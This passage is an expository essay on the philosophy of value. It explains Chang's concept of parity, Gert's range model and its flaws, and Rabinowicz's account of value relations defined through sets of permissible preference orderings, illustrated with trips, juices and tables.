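# Parity as disagreement among permissible preference orderings

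## Comparing options when neither is better

In the theory of value, two options are "on a par" when they can be compared, but neither is better and they are not equally good. Ruth Chang (2002) argued in *The Possibility of Parity* that such pairs can exist. Wlodek Rabinowicz (2008) then offered a formal model of them in *Value Relations*. The model is based on the idea that two options are on a par when someone who knows both may prefer either one without making a mistake.

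Both departed from a view that most writers on value had taken for granted, which Chang calls the Trichotomy Thesis. On this view, if two things are comparable, the first is better than the second, worse than it, or equally good. Lengths work this way, since either one stick is longer than another or they are the same length. Chang suspects that the thesis appeals to people partly because it makes comparisons of beauty or careers work like comparisons of length. Anyone who accepts the thesis must conclude that two things are incomparable if none of the three relations holds between them.

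A comparison is always made in some respect. Mozart is a better composer than Michelangelo and a worse sculptor, and it is hard to say how the two compare as creative artists. Chang calls the respect in which things are compared the "covering consideration". Strictly speaking, "better" relates three things: x is better than y with respect to V. V can be a bare list of whatever matters to a choice, such as salary, interest and free time when choosing a career. If V does not apply to the things, the question of how they compare with respect to V does not arise. Chang (2013), in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*, gives the example of comparing the number four with dreams for tastiness.

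### The small-improvement argument

Suppose a traveller can take a trip to Australia or a trip to South Africa, and let V be how good the offer is for her, with everything she cares about included. She knows both countries, has thought it over, and finds neither trip better. It is tempting to conclude that they are equally good. Rabinowicz's example adds a third option, the same trip to Australia with a bonus of $100, and the argument then goes like this:

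1. Neither trip is better than the other.
2. Australia with the bonus is better than Australia without it.
3. Australia with the bonus is not better than South Africa.
4. If two things are equally good, whatever is better than one of them is better than the other.
5. So the two trips are not equally good.

If Australia and South Africa were equally good, then by 2 and 4 the $100 bonus would make Australia better, contrary to 3. A hundred dollars would break an exact tie, but it does not seem enough to settle a choice between the Great Barrier Reef and the Cape.

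Chang named the argument, but it had appeared earlier. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* recounts, Leonard Savage hinted at a version about preferences in 1954, Duncan Luce published one in 1958 that he credited to Howard Raiffa, and Ronald de Sousa discussed it in 1974. Joseph Raz, Derek Parfit and Walter Sinnott-Armstrong later applied it to value.

The main doubts are about premises 1 and 3. Perhaps one trip really is better, or the two really are equal, and the traveller just can't tell. One of Chang's two replies is a case in which ignorance seems to be ruled out. Someone tastes a cup of coffee and a cup of jasmine tea, and neither tastes better to her. A slightly more fragrant jasmine would taste better than the first one but still not better than the coffee. Nothing relevant is hidden from her, and she is the authority on how things taste to her.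 This reply is convincing for drinks. It is less convincing for holidays, because the traveller knows what she enjoys much better than she knows how either trip will turn out.

The other reply does not depend on a verdict about any particular pair. With a large enough bonus, the Australian trip is better than the South African one, and with a large enough surcharge it is worse. Assume that adding a single dollar never changes it from worse to better. Then some version in between is neither better nor worse than the South African trip. That version cannot be equal to it either, because fifty cents more would then make it better and fifty cents less would make it worse, so a single dollar would change it from worse to better, contrary to the assumption. The reasoning is valid, so a critic has to challenge the assumption about the dollar. John Broome and others would attribute the whole pattern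 to vagueness in the word "better".

### Chang's fourth relation

Suppose the argument succeeds. Its conclusion is purely negative: the trips are not better, not worse and not equal. To get from there to "incomparable" one needs the Trichotomy Thesis as a further premise, and that is the premise Chang rejects. (The Stanford Encyclopedia keeps the word "incommensurable" for the negative condition alone, so that incomparable pairs are only one kind of incommensurable pair.)

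Chang counts two things as comparable when some positive relation holds between them. A positive relation, such as "better than", describes how two things stand to each other, while "not better than" only rules something out. Nothing in this account limits the positive relations to three. Someone who recognised only "better" and "worse" would count two equally good things as incomparable, having overlooked a relation. Defenders of the trichotomy of "better", "worse" and "equally good" may have overlooked one too, which Chang calls parity.

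Her positive argument, the chaining argument, uses Mozart, Michelangelo and an imaginary, very bad sculptor named Talentlessi. Mozart is clearly comparable with Talentlessi because he is far more creative. Many small improvements, each in a single respect, lead from Talentlessi to Michelangelo. If no such improvement can turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one, then Mozart is also comparable with Michelangelo, and a fourth relation must hold between them because none of the three usual ones does.

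This argument looks like a heap paradox. Someone with one pound is not rich, and one more pound never makes someone rich, so after enough steps a millionaire is not rich. Chang replied that not every argument of this form is a fallacy (mathematical induction has the same form), and that comparability, unlike wealth, does not seem to come in degrees. She also limited the principle to cases where one balances one respect against another. Under a fixed rule, the principle can fail. Suppose one state of society is better than another if and only if somebody is better off in it and nobody is worse off. For two people, the welfare levels (10, 9) and (9, 10) are then incomparable, but raising the second state's 9 to 10 makes it better than the first.

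Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, found a gap in this defence. Chang argues mainly against the idea that Mozart and Michelangelo are themselves a borderline case of "more creative". Even if they are not, the two might still be definitely incomparable, with the borderline cases lower down the chain, among sculptors who are neither clearly comparable with Mozart nor clearly incomparable with him. Each small step would look harmless for the same reason that each extra pound does. This seems right, and it leaves the chaining argument too weak to persuade anyone who believes that Mozart and Michelangelo are incomparable. Rabinowicz notes the resemblance to a heap paradox but does not pursue it, because he wants to show that parity is conceptually possible and does not need Chang's arguments that it exists to do so.

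Chang acknowledges a second shortfall. She argues by elimination that because the pair is comparable and none of the three familiar relations holds, a fourth must hold. Even if every step is sound, we learn very little about what that fourth relation is.

### "Better" as "what one ought to prefer"

Rabinowicz looks for the missing content in an old idea about value. In 1889 Franz Brentano proposed that a thing is good when it is correct to love it, and that one good is better than another when it is correct to prefer it for its own sake. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen (2004), in *The Strike of the Demon*, follow the idea from Brentano through C. D. Broad and A. C. Ewing to T. M. Scanlon, who revived it in 1998. They call it the fitting-attitude analysis: to be valuable is to be something one ought to favour. Different values go with different ways of favouring, so that the admirable is what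 one ought to admire and the desirable what one ought to desire. For comparisons the relevant attitude is preference, and the three usual relations come out as follows:

- x is better than y if and only if one ought to prefer x to y;
- x is worse than y if and only if one ought to prefer y to x;
- x and y are equally good if and only if one ought to be indifferent between them.

"One" here means anyone familiar with both options, so a person who knows nothing about South Africa is not required to rank it correctly.

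The analysis is attractive because, if "better" just means "what one ought to prefer", there is no mystery about why we ought to prefer the better option. But it risks being circular. David Ross objected that to admire a thing is partly to think it good, in which case "good" appears inside its own definition. Ewing answered that we admire things for their ordinary features, such as a person's courage, without having to think about goodness. Rabinowicz avoids the same circularity for "better" by treating a preference as a disposition to choose, not as a belief that one option is better.

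A harder difficulty is the "wrong kind of reason" problem. Roger Crisp imagined an evil demon who will inflict severe pain on you unless you prefer a certain saucer of mud. The threat gives you an excellent reason to prefer the mud, but the mud is still worthless. Similar threats would upset any of the comparisons above. If the demon threatens everyone who fails to prefer the plain Australian trip to the one with the bonus, it seems that one ought to prefer the plain trip, though it is clearly the worse offer. If he threatens everyone who is not indifferent between Australia and South Africa, the two trips become equally good by the definition. The analysis therefore has to count only reasons that bear on the value of the options.

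This is difficult to do in general terms. Derek Parfit distinguished reasons that come from the object of an attitude from reasons that come from the attitude itself. The saucer of mud fits his distinction well, because the reason for the preference is the benefit of having it, not anything about the mud. But if the demon will kill you unless you admire *him*, that is a fact about the object of your admiration, and it does not make him admirable. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen tried several other criteria and ended up unsure whether the problem has a solution. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitting Attitude Theories of Value*, many recent defenders take "fitting" as a basic notion and say that the threat gives you a reason to value the mud without making the mud merit it. Critics reply that they have no independent grasp of what "fitting" means. The lack of a general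 criterion may matter less in practice, since a demon's threat is easy to recognise and set aside without one.

Partiality is harder to set aside. A friend and a stranger are drowning, and you can save only one. Other things being equal, the two rescues seem equally good, yet it seems fitting for you to prefer that your friend is saved. The stranger's friends may fittingly prefer the opposite. If opposite fitting preferences were enough for parity, the rescues would be on a par and not equal, which is the wrong answer for anyone who thinks betterness is the same for everybody. An account of parity in terms of preferences therefore has to specify whose preferences count, and from what standpoint. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports no widely accepted solution.

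Some other apparent counterexamples disappear once we specify the respect in which the options are compared. Michael Slote describes a hotel manager who gives a destitute family an ordinary room. He thinks the presidential suite is better but does not prefer it, apparently without any fault. Rabinowicz answers that the suite is better as accommodation but not as shelter, which is what the manager has in mind.

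### Orderings, gaps and partial orders

The model works with whole rankings and not with one pair at a time, so it needs a few terms. An *ordering* is a ranking of all the options under consideration. Here are three people's orderings of the three trips, best at the top:

| Ana | Ben | Carl |
|---|---|---|
| South Africa | Australia + $100 | Australia + $100 |
| Australia + $100 | Australia and South Africa, tied | Australia |
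| Australia | | *South Africa: no place relative to either* |

Ana's and Ben's orderings are *complete*, meaning that for every pair of options, they either prefer one or are indifferent between the two. Carl prefers Australia with the bonus to Australia without it, but between South Africa and either version of Australia, he has no preference and is not indifferent. His ordering is therefore incomplete, with a *gap* at each of those two pairs.

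The $100 bonus distinguishes a gap from a tie. Ben is indifferent between the trips without the bonus, so if he prefers Australia with the bonus to Australia without it, he must also prefer Australia with the bonus to South Africa. Carl, who has a gap between the trips, need not. Rabinowicz builds this difference into his definition of a preference ordering. Preference is asymmetric (nobody prefers x to y and also y to x) and transitive (whoever prefers x to y and y to z prefers x to z). Indifference is also transitive, and it is symmetric (whoever is indifferent between x and y is indifferent between y and x). If someone is indifferent between x and y, anything she prefers to one she also prefers to the other, and anything she ranks below one she also ranks below the other. An ordering can meet all these conditions and still have gaps.

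A *partial order* is a single ranking that may leave some pairs unranked. Carl's preferences form one. So does the relation "better than", if the premises about the trips are true: Australia with the bonus is better than Australia without it, and South Africa is neither better nor worse than either. The gaps in Carl's ordering are facts about him, but the gaps in betterness are facts about the trips, so they remain even for Ana, who has a definite preference about every pair and may be making no mistake.

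Rabinowicz's model begins with that last possibility, and with Gert's distinction between preferences one must have and those one merely may have. Someone who thinks the two trips are incomparable and someone who thinks they are on a par can draw the same partial order, with South Africa off to one side, and agree completely about which trips are better than which. What, then, does calling the trips on a par add to saying that neither is better and that they are not equally good?

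## Ranges of permissible preference strength: Gert's first model

Joshua Gert argued in *Value and Parity* (2004) that when two options are on a par, people may prefer either one. Someone who knows both trips may prefer Australia or South Africa, but doesn't have to prefer either.

### Requirement and permission

Brentano and his successors explained value by what one *ought* to favour. As far as Rabinowicz knows, none of them had used the weaker notion of what one *may* favour. The two notions are linked, since one ought to prefer x to y exactly when it is impermissible not to. "Better", "worse" and "equally good" each correspond to a required attitude. Where no attitude is required, several can each be permissible, though not all at once, and Gert locates parity among these cases.

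Gert did not discuss incomparability, but Rabinowicz extends the idea by calling two options incomparable when it is impermissible to prefer either one or to be indifferent between them. So those who call the trips on a par and those who call them incomparable disagree only about which preferences are permissible.

*Modeling parity and incomparability* (Rabinowicz 2007) quotes Gert's claim that "preference and valuation are not the same thing". A person's preferences show in the choices she is disposed to make, and her valuations in the choices she is disposed to regard as rational. Ana, for instance, prefers South Africa to Australia with the bonus. If she also thinks that Ben makes no mistake in preferring the opposite, she prefers South Africa without thinking it better. Most people have many preferences of this kind, and Gert remarks that we seldom regard our own preferences as the only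 rational ones.

Gert presented his model as a defence of the Trichotomy Thesis, because he thought he could explain parity in familiar terms. Chang (2005), in *Parity, Interval Value, and Choice*, replied that he had explained "better" and "equally good" in the same terms, so parity was no less real than they were. Defining every colour by wavelength does not show that red is any less a colour than blue. Rabinowicz agrees with her on this point. He thinks Gert's idea removes the need for a fourth attitude besides preferring, dispreferring and being indifferent, but leaves parity as a fourth way for options to be comparable.

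Chang doubts that choice can define value at all, and also objects that a test based on permissible choices cannot distinguish parity from incomparability. Gert first describes the better option as the one it would be a mistake not to choose. But if two options are incomparable, choosing either is no mistake, because reason does not settle the matter. Gert's formal model is about preferences, and a test based on permissible preferences can distinguish parity from incomparability, provided that a person can choose an option without preferring it.

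### The Range Rule

Gert assumes, as an idealisation, that we can measure how strongly someone prefers an option. More than one strength may be permissible for the same option, so each option gets a range, from the lowest permissible strength to the highest. Only the order of the numbers matters, so a strength of 20 is greater than a strength of 10 but need not be twice as great.

Suppose the range for Australia is [10, 40] and the range for South Africa is [5, 30]. Gert assumes that any strength from one range may be combined with any strength from the other. A traveller may then have strength 20 for both trips and be indifferent. She may have 30 for Australia and 10 for South Africa, and prefer Australia. Or she may have 12 for Australia and 28 for South Africa, and prefer South Africa. Since opposite preferences are permissible, the trips are on a par.

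Now compare Australia with a weekend at an airport hotel, whose range is [5, 9]. Even the weakest permissible preference for Australia, 10, is stronger than the strongest permissible preference for the hotel. Every permissible combination puts Australia first, so one ought to prefer it. Gert's definition of "better", the Range Rule, generalises this:

x is better than y if and only if the lowest permissible strength for x is higher than the highest permissible strength for y.

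The rule accommodates the three trips in the small-improvement argument. Let the ranges be [10, 20] for Australia, [21, 31] for Australia with the $100 bonus, and [15, 25] for South Africa. Australia with the bonus is better than Australia without it, because the bottom of its range, 21, is higher than the top of the other, 20. The range for South Africa overlaps both of the others, so South Africa is neither better nor worse than either version of the Australian trip. Gert's own example, which compares a week of itching from poison ivy, a day of it, and the pain of a dental filling, has the same structure.

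Two ranges can overlap in several ways. For example, they may be staggered or identical, or one may lie inside the other. Gert thought these cases too varied to fall under one relation, so he kept the word "parity" for a narrower group. On his definition, two options are on a par only if it is permissible to prefer either and both compare in the same way with every third option, so that whatever is better than one is better than the other.

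Gert's definition is much too strict. If the trips to Australia and South Africa without the bonus were on a par in Gert's sense, Australia with the bonus would have to be better than South Africa, contrary to the small-improvement argument. The definition thus excludes the pairs for which Chang introduced parity, and Rabinowicz drops the extra condition.

### A bonus for South Africa

The Range Rule fails when we add a fourth option, the South African trip with a $100 bonus. If the bonus is too small to make Australia better than South Africa, it is presumably also too small to make South Africa better than Australia. Each trip with the bonus should then be better than the same trip without it, but not better than the other trip without it.

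The ranges above cannot be extended in this way. For the bonus to improve the South African trip, the range for the improved trip must start above 25. But the range for plain Australia ends at 20, so South Africa with the bonus would also be better than plain Australia. Rabinowicz proves that no other numbers would avoid the problem. A and S stand for the plain trips, and A+ and S+ for the trips with the bonus.

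1. A+ is better than A, so the lowest strength for A+ is above the highest for A.
2. S+ is better than S, so the lowest strength for S+ is above the highest for S.
3. Either the highest strength for A is at least as high as the highest for S, or the reverse.
4. If A has the higher top (or they are equal), the lowest strength for A+ is also above the highest for S, so A+ is better than S.
5. If S has the higher top, the lowest strength for S+ is also above the highest for A, so S+ is better than A.

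Either way, the improved version of one trip is better than the plain version of the other. Rabinowicz says he learned this point from Sven Danielsson in the 1970s.

Chang found much the same obstacle using only a pair of options. When two options have overlapping ranges, at least one has a range that reaches as high as the other's. Under the Range Rule, any improved version of that option must have a range that starts above the old top, and so above the whole of the other range. Even a slight improvement therefore makes that option better than the other. But if the options are on a par, it should be possible to improve either of them slightly without this happening.

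The problem arises because, under the Range Rule, a small bonus of $100 makes the Australian trip better only if the weakest permissible preference for the trip with the bonus is stronger than the strongest permissible preference for the trip without it. It is hard to believe that this condition is met. If people may reasonably differ a great deal in how keen they are on Australia, they may differ about as much once the bonus is included. Plausible ranges would be [10, 30] without the bonus and [11, 31] with it, which overlap almost completely.

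Gert modelled his ranges on a similar treatment of imprecise probabilities, and Rabinowicz shows that the same difficulty arises there. Someone may think that snow in Oslo next Christmas is neither more nor less probable than the government of Peru losing its next election, without thinking the two equally probable. Adding "and the next roll of this die will not be a six" to either proposition makes it somewhat less probable, but perhaps not less probable than the other. The two propositions and their less probable versions then have the same structure as the four trips, and no intervals can represent them under the Range Rule.

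### Equal and incomparable options

Gert's model also has a problem with equality, because it requires indifference between two options only if both ranges consist of the same single number. If both ranges were [10, 40], someone could have a preference of strength 30 for the first option and 10 for the second, and so permissibly prefer the first. Gert accepted that equality would be rare.

Chang drew the more drastic conclusion that an option with a range of strengths is not even as good as itself, because it has the same range as itself and identical ranges do not guarantee equality. Rabinowicz points out that a range consists of the preference strengths a person may have for an option, and nobody can have two different strengths for the same option at the same time. Everyone is therefore indifferent between Australia and Australia, however wide the range.

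But Chang has a second version of the argument, about an option and its twin, which the correction does not affect. Suppose two tickets for the same tour differ only in their serial numbers, and both have the range [10, 40]. Because they are two things, a person can have a different strength of preference for each. The model permits a strength of 30 for one ticket and 10 for its duplicate, and so permits a preference between them. Gert could perhaps accept that equality is rare among very different options, but it is much harder to accept that duplicates are not equally good.

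The model leaves almost no room for incomparability. If two options each have at least one permissible strength, then some combination of strengths is permissible, and every combination amounts to a preference or to indifference. The only way to make two options incomparable is to give one an empty range, with no permissible strengths, and that option is then incomparable with everything. In Chang's two-person welfare example, giving (10, 9) an empty range would make it incomparable with (9, 10), as intended, but also with (10, 10), even though (10, 10) is obviously better. Gert could reply that his model is meant only for options that are all comparable, but then he cannot use it to explain how parity differs from incomparability.

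### Raising both bounds

Since the trouble with small improvements comes from forbidding any overlap, an obvious repair is to allow some. Under what Rabinowicz calls the Weakened Range Rule, x is better than y if and only if both ends of the range for x are higher than the corresponding ends of the range for y. This works for the four trips:

| Trip | Lowest strength | Highest strength |
|---|---|---|
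| Australia | 10 | 30 |
| Australia + $100 | 11 | 31 |
| South Africa | 5 | 40 |
| South Africa + $100 | 6 | 41 |

Each bonus raises both ends of a range by one. The South African ranges start lower and end higher than the Australian ones, so neither South African trip is better or worse than either Australian one.

But the repaired model permits preferences for worse options. A traveller may have a preference of strength 28 for plain Australia and 12 for Australia with the $100 bonus, since each number lies within its option's range. She then prefers the trip without the bonus, although the rule makes the trip with the bonus better. If "better" means "what one ought to prefer", this is a contradiction. To avoid it, the model would have to forbid this combination of strengths, but a list of separate ranges cannot exclude combinations.

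One could avoid this objection by taking the numbers to measure amounts of value instead of strengths of preference. Chang leaves both readings open. She considers a rule close to the weakened one, under which two options are equal when their ranges are identical and on a par when one range lies strictly inside the other. She proves, under modest assumptions, that no other rule for comparing intervals allows parity, so if this rule fails, intervals can't represent parity. Her assumptions include that "better than" is transitive and that either of two options on a par can be slightly improved without becoming better than the other.

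She tests it with fruit juice. Suppose apple, orange and pineapple juice are on a par in taste, and a cocktail of any two may taste better than either of its ingredients but not better than the third juice. Under Chang's rule the three ranges have to be nested, for example [10, 40] for pineapple, [15, 35] for orange and [20, 30] for apple. An apple and pineapple cocktail that is better than both its ingredients must then have a lower end of at least 20 and an upper end of at least 40, which also makes it better than orange. If a different juice has the middle range, the same problem arises for the cocktail of the other two.

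Rabinowicz, drawing on the mathematician Peter Fishburn, explains the failure by the *dimension* of a partial order. A partial order can usually be extended in many ways to a complete ranking without ties that keeps everything the partial order already ranks. The dimension is the smallest number of such rankings that together give back the original order, because they agree on every pair it ranks and disagree on every pair it leaves unranked. The four trips have dimension two. One ranking can put both Australian trips above both South African ones, and the other can do the reverse, with each bonus trip above its plain version in both.

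The juices and cocktails have dimension three. These rankings, with the best at the top, are enough:

| Pineapple high | Apple high | Orange high |
|---|---|---|
| orange-pineapple | apple-orange | apple-orange |
| apple-pineapple | apple-pineapple | orange-pineapple |
| pineapple | apple | orange |
| apple-orange | orange-pineapple | apple-pineapple |
| apple | orange | pineapple |
| orange | pineapple | apple |

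Two rankings would be too few. The apple-orange cocktail is not better than pineapple juice, so at least one ranking must put pineapple juice above it. That ranking also puts both cocktails containing pineapple above pineapple juice, and puts plain apple and plain orange below the apple-orange cocktail. Apple and orange are therefore below every cocktail in that ranking. Since each ranking can put only one juice above the cocktail that lacks it, the three juices need three rankings.

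An interval supplies only two numbers for each option. Its lower ends give one ranking of the options and its upper ends give another, and the weakened rule counts an option as better when it is higher in both. By a theorem that Dushnik and Miller proved in 1941, the rule can represent structures of dimension two or less and no others. (Gert's original rule has a different limit: it can represent some structures of higher dimension, but not the four trips.)

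Structures of dimension three can arise without odd facts about taste. Rabinowicz constructs one from options that differ slightly in three good features, where more of each feature is always better but nobody can say whether a small gain in one makes up for a small loss in another. Jobs that differ in pay, interest and free time could easily be like this. A third number for each option would be enough to represent the three juices, but four juices, with a cocktail for every three of them, would need a fourth number. Once we add numbers in this way, each column of numbers is a ranking of all the options.

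### Permissible combinations

In a later paper, Rabinowicz calls the interval approach too "atomistic" because it specifies which strengths are permissible for each option separately, but not which ones a person may have together. Strength 28 for plain Australia may be reasonable, and so may strength 12 for Australia with the bonus, but it is unreasonable to have both. Permissions therefore have to apply to combinations of attitudes, and Rabinowicz applies them to whole rankings of the options. This resolves the difficulty with the four trips, because every permissible ranking can put each bonus trip above its plain version while the rankings differ over Australia and South Africa.

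In 2015 Gert accepted that Chang and Rabinowicz had found serious formal faults in his model, and he proposed an improved version that still used intervals. He cared less about the new model than about its derivation from a response-dependent account of practical rationality, which explains what it is rational to do by how people respond to choices. He meant the derivation to help explain why we have a concept of parity that fits Rabinowicz's model, and he concluded that his, Chang's and Rabinowicz's views support one another.

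## The set of permissible orderings and the value relations it defines

Rabinowicz uses K for the set of all orderings of the options that someone familiar with them may have without error. How two options compare in value depends on where they stand in each of these orderings. For example, Australia with the $100 bonus is better than plain Australia if it ranks higher in every ordering in K.

### What an ordering has to be like

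We can build an ordering from a single relation, *weak preference*. Someone weakly prefers x to y when she either prefers x or is indifferent between the two. Any pair of options therefore raises two yes-or-no questions, and the answers fix her attitude:

| Does she weakly prefer x to y? | Does she weakly prefer y to x? | Attitude |
|---|---|---|
| yes | no | she prefers x |
| no | yes | she prefers y |
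| yes | yes | she is indifferent |
| no | no | she has a gap |

Weak preference must be reflexive (everyone weakly prefers each option to itself) and transitive (whoever weakly prefers x to y and y to z weakly prefers x to z). The earlier rules for preference and indifference follow from these two conditions. For instance, Ben weakly prefers Australia with the bonus to plain Australia, and plain Australia to South Africa, so he weakly prefers Australia with the bonus to South Africa. If he also weakly preferred South Africa to Australia with the bonus, then by transitivity he would weakly prefer plain Australia to Australia with the bonus, which he does not.

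An ordering does not show how strongly anyone prefers one option to another, and it need not correspond to an assignment of numbers to the options. If it did, every pair of options would be comparable, because given any two numbers, either one is larger or they are equal.

Without the gaps, nothing in K could correspond to incomparability. The gaps are also one difference between the model and an older idea of the economist Amartya Sen. As Rabinowicz explains, Sen also looked for what several orderings have in common, in *On Economic Inequality* (1973). But Sen's orderings ranked things by their value, each from the standpoint of particular value commitments, and they were complete, so gaps appeared only in the result.

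### The definitions

With K in place, the definitions are short. In each row, "every" and "some" refer to the orderings in K.

| Relation between x and y | Condition |
|---|---|
| x is better than y | x comes above y in every ordering |
| x is worse than y | x comes below y in every ordering |
| x and y are equally good | x and y are tied in every ordering |
| x and y are on a par | x comes above y in some ordering and below y in some other |
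| x and y are incomparable | every ordering has a gap between x and y |
| x and y are weakly incomparable | some ordering has a gap between x and y |
| x and y are comparable | some ordering has no gap between x and y |
| x and y are fully comparable | no ordering has a gap between x and y |
| x and y are fully on a par | they are on a par and fully comparable |

Betterness is the intersection of the permissible preferences, so x is better than y exactly when every permissible ordering ranks x above y. Parity needs at least two permissible orderings, one ranking x above y and another ranking y above x, since no single ordering can do both.

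Some of the relations overlap. Incomparable options are always weakly incomparable, and two options can be both comparable and weakly incomparable if it is permissible to prefer the first and also permissible to leave the two unranked. Whether parity should require full comparability is a matter of choice, and Rabinowicz defines a narrower version that requires it and a broader one that does not.

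Which orderings belong to K depends on the options and on the respect in which we are comparing them, and nothing in the table determines this. Rabinowicz admits that the definitions add nothing to the informal idea that the better option is the one we ought to prefer. He welcomes this, because using a formal model to settle questions left open by the informal analysis might settle them arbitrarily. Whatever the model adds comes from the conditions on each ordering and from the assumption that K is not empty.

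### The four trips

Ana's and Ben's rankings can also include the South African trip with a $100 bonus. Ana still puts South Africa first, and Ben is still indifferent between the two trips without the bonus. A new traveller, Dora, is as keen on Australia as Ana is on South Africa.

| Ana | Ben | Dora |
|---|---|---|
| South Africa + $100 | Australia + $100 and South Africa + $100, tied | Australia + $100 |
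| South Africa | Australia and South Africa, tied | Australia |
| Australia + $100 | | South Africa + $100 |
| Australia | | South Africa |

Rabinowicz (2009), in *Values Compared*, uses three orderings of the same shape for Mozart, Michelangelo and a slightly improved version of each. Suppose that K contains just these three. Four options make six pairs, and the position of the first trip relative to the second is as follows:

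| First trip | Second trip | Ana | Ben | Dora | The first trip is |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia + $100 | Australia | above | above | above | better |
| South Africa + $100 | South Africa | above | above | above | better |
| Australia | South Africa | below | tied | above | on a par |
| Australia + $100 | South Africa + $100 | below | tied | above | on a par |
| Australia + $100 | South Africa | below | above | above | on a par |
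| Australia | South Africa + $100 | below | below | above | on a par |

Each bonus improves its own trip and makes no other difference. Gert's Range Rule could not produce this pattern. The pattern does not depend on Ben's ordering. It is enough that every ordering in K puts each bonus trip above its plain version, that one puts plain Australia above South Africa with the bonus, and that another puts plain South Africa above Australia with the bonus. The remaining comparisons follow by transitivity. In Dora's ordering, for example, Australia with the bonus is above plain Australia, which is above South Africa with the bonus, which is above plain South Africa.

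Carl also ranks each bonus trip above its plain version, but he has gaps everywhere else. If his ordering is also permissible, the last four pairs in the table are still on a par, but no longer *fully* on a par. If his ordering is the only permissible one, those four pairs are incomparable. Each bonus trip is still better than its plain version, but neither trip is better in any other pair.

### What the model guarantees

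Since every ordering in K obeys the same rules, we can use those rules to prove properties of the value relations. If x is better than y and y is better than z, then every ordering in K ranks x above y and y above z. By transitivity, every ordering also ranks x above z, so x is better than z. Equal goodness is transitive for the same reason.

One premise of the small-improvement argument was that whatever is better than one of two equally good things is better than the other. This is a theorem in the model. If x and y are equally good, they are tied in every ordering, so anything ranked above x in every ordering is also ranked above y in every ordering.

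Parity is also preserved when one item is replaced by another that is equally good. Suppose z is on a par with x, and x and y are equally good. Then one ordering in K has z above x, and another has z below x. Since x and y are tied in both, z is above y in one and below y in the other, so z and y are on a par. Similarly, if z is incomparable with x, it is incomparable with y, because any ordering that ranked z above, below or level with y would rank it the same way relative to x.

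Parity is not transitive. Australia with the bonus is on a par with South Africa, and South Africa is on a par with plain Australia, but Australia with the bonus is better than plain Australia. Nothing is on a par with itself, because no ordering ranks an option above itself. The two tickets that differ only in their serial numbers are equally good if every permissible ordering ties them, even if people disagree about where the pair ranks among the other options.

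These results are only as secure as the conditions on the orderings. If someone could without error prefer x to y, y to z and z to x, then K would have to include intransitive preferences, and the proof that betterness is transitive would fail. Rabinowicz finds this dependence worrying because many people think that "better" is transitive by definition, while the norm that our preferences ought to be transitive is plausible but less certain. He conceded in 2009 that he did not know how to remove this weakness, and he later changed his account of preference partly to do so.

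### Why K must not be empty

The model assumes that at least one ordering is permissible, so K is not empty. If K were empty, it would be trivially true that x comes above y in every ordering in K, and also that y comes above x. Every option would then be both better and worse than every other.

The model excludes situations in which every attitude to a pair of options is a mistake. If it is wrong to prefer x, to prefer y or to be indifferent, then it must be permissible to have none of these attitudes. Rabinowicz points out that philosophers who believe in dilemmas where every option is forbidden might not accept this. They could say that someone facing a terrible choice is wrong to rank the options and also wrong not to rank them. The closest the model can come to representing such a case is to classify the options as incomparable.

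The assumption also rules out conflicts that appear only when we consider several pairs together. Suppose one ought to prefer x to y, y to z and z to x. One attitude is permissible toward each pair, but no transitive ordering contains all three preferences, so K would have no members. Larry Temkin and Stuart Rachels, who have argued that betterness is not transitive, would therefore have to reject the model.

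### Fifteen relations

There are four possible attitudes to any pair of options x and y: preferring x, preferring y, being indifferent, and having a gap. Each is either permissible or not, which gives 2⁴ = 16 combinations. At least one must be permissible because K is not empty, so fifteen combinations remain. Rabinowicz lists them below, with a plus sign for each permissible attitude.

| Type | Prefer x | Indifferent | Prefer y | Gap | Name |
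|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | + | | | | x is better |
| 2 | + | + | | | |
| 3 | | + | | | equally good |
| 4 | | + | + | | |
| 5 | | | + | | x is worse |
| 6 | + | | + | | fully on a par |
| 7 | + | + | + | | fully on a par |
| 8 | + | | + | + | on a par |
| 9 | + | + | + | + | on a par |
| 10 | + | | | + | |
| 11 | + | + | | + | |
| 12 | | + | | + | |
| 13 | | + | + | + | |
| 14 | | | + | + | |
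| 15 | | | | + | incomparable |

His 2011 paper numbers some of the types differently. Options are fully comparable in types 1 to 7 and weakly incomparable in types 8 to 15. "Better", "worse", "equally good" and "incomparable" each correspond to a single type, but parity covers four, types 6 to 9. In Ana, Ben and Dora's orderings, the plain trips are an example of type 7. Australia with the bonus and plain South Africa are an example of type 6, because none of the travellers is indifferent between them.

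If the table is right, Chang was too cautious in adding only parity to the familiar relations, since seven of the fifteen types fall outside better, worse, equal, on a par and incomparable. Type 10 is easy to imagine. If the bonus on the Australian trip were raised to a few thousand dollars, perhaps nobody could reasonably prefer plain South Africa or be indifferent, but a traveller like Carl, who cannot weigh the reef against the Cape, might still be entitled to have no attitude. The Australian offer would then not be better, because one need not prefer it. It wouldn't be on a par with the other trip either, because preferring South Africa would be a mistake. A still larger bonus might make Carl's lack of an attitude a mistake too, and the Australian offer would then be better.

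### "At least as good as"

Types 2 and 4 also lack ordinary names, though one phrase fits them. Suppose the Australian trip comes with a free museum pass that nobody has to use. A traveller who likes museums prefers the trip with the pass, and one who never visits them is indifferent. Preferring the trip without it would be a mistake. The trip with the pass therefore stands in the type 2 relation to the trip without it.

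The trip with the pass is not better than the trip without it, because indifference between them is permissible. They are not equally good, because preferring the trip with the pass is also permissible, and they are not on a par, because preferring the trip without it is not. But it seems right to call the trip with the pass *at least as good as* the trip without it, so Rabinowicz uses this phrase for types 1, 2 and 3, in which one must either prefer x to y or be indifferent. In types 3, 4 and 5, x is at most as good as y.

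The usual definition of "at least as good as" is "better or equally good", which covers only types 1 and 3. Rabinowicz concludes that we have to give up this definition. Economists often do the reverse and define "better" as "at least as good, but not the other way round". This definition also fails, because the trip with the pass would count as better even though one need not prefer it.

The definition of "better" in terms of "at least as good as" fails, but "equally good" can still be defined that way, contrary to what he says. If x is at least as good as y and y is at least as good as x, then everyone must weakly prefer each to the other. They are therefore tied in every ordering, and so equally good.

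Under a model in Chang's *Making Comparisons Count* (2002), two options are on a par whenever neither is better and they are not equally good, so pairs of type 2 would be on a par. Rabinowicz finds this implausible, and he seems right. Parity is supposed to be symmetric, whereas the pass can only count in favour of the trip that includes it.

### Must indifference be permissible when opposite preferences are?

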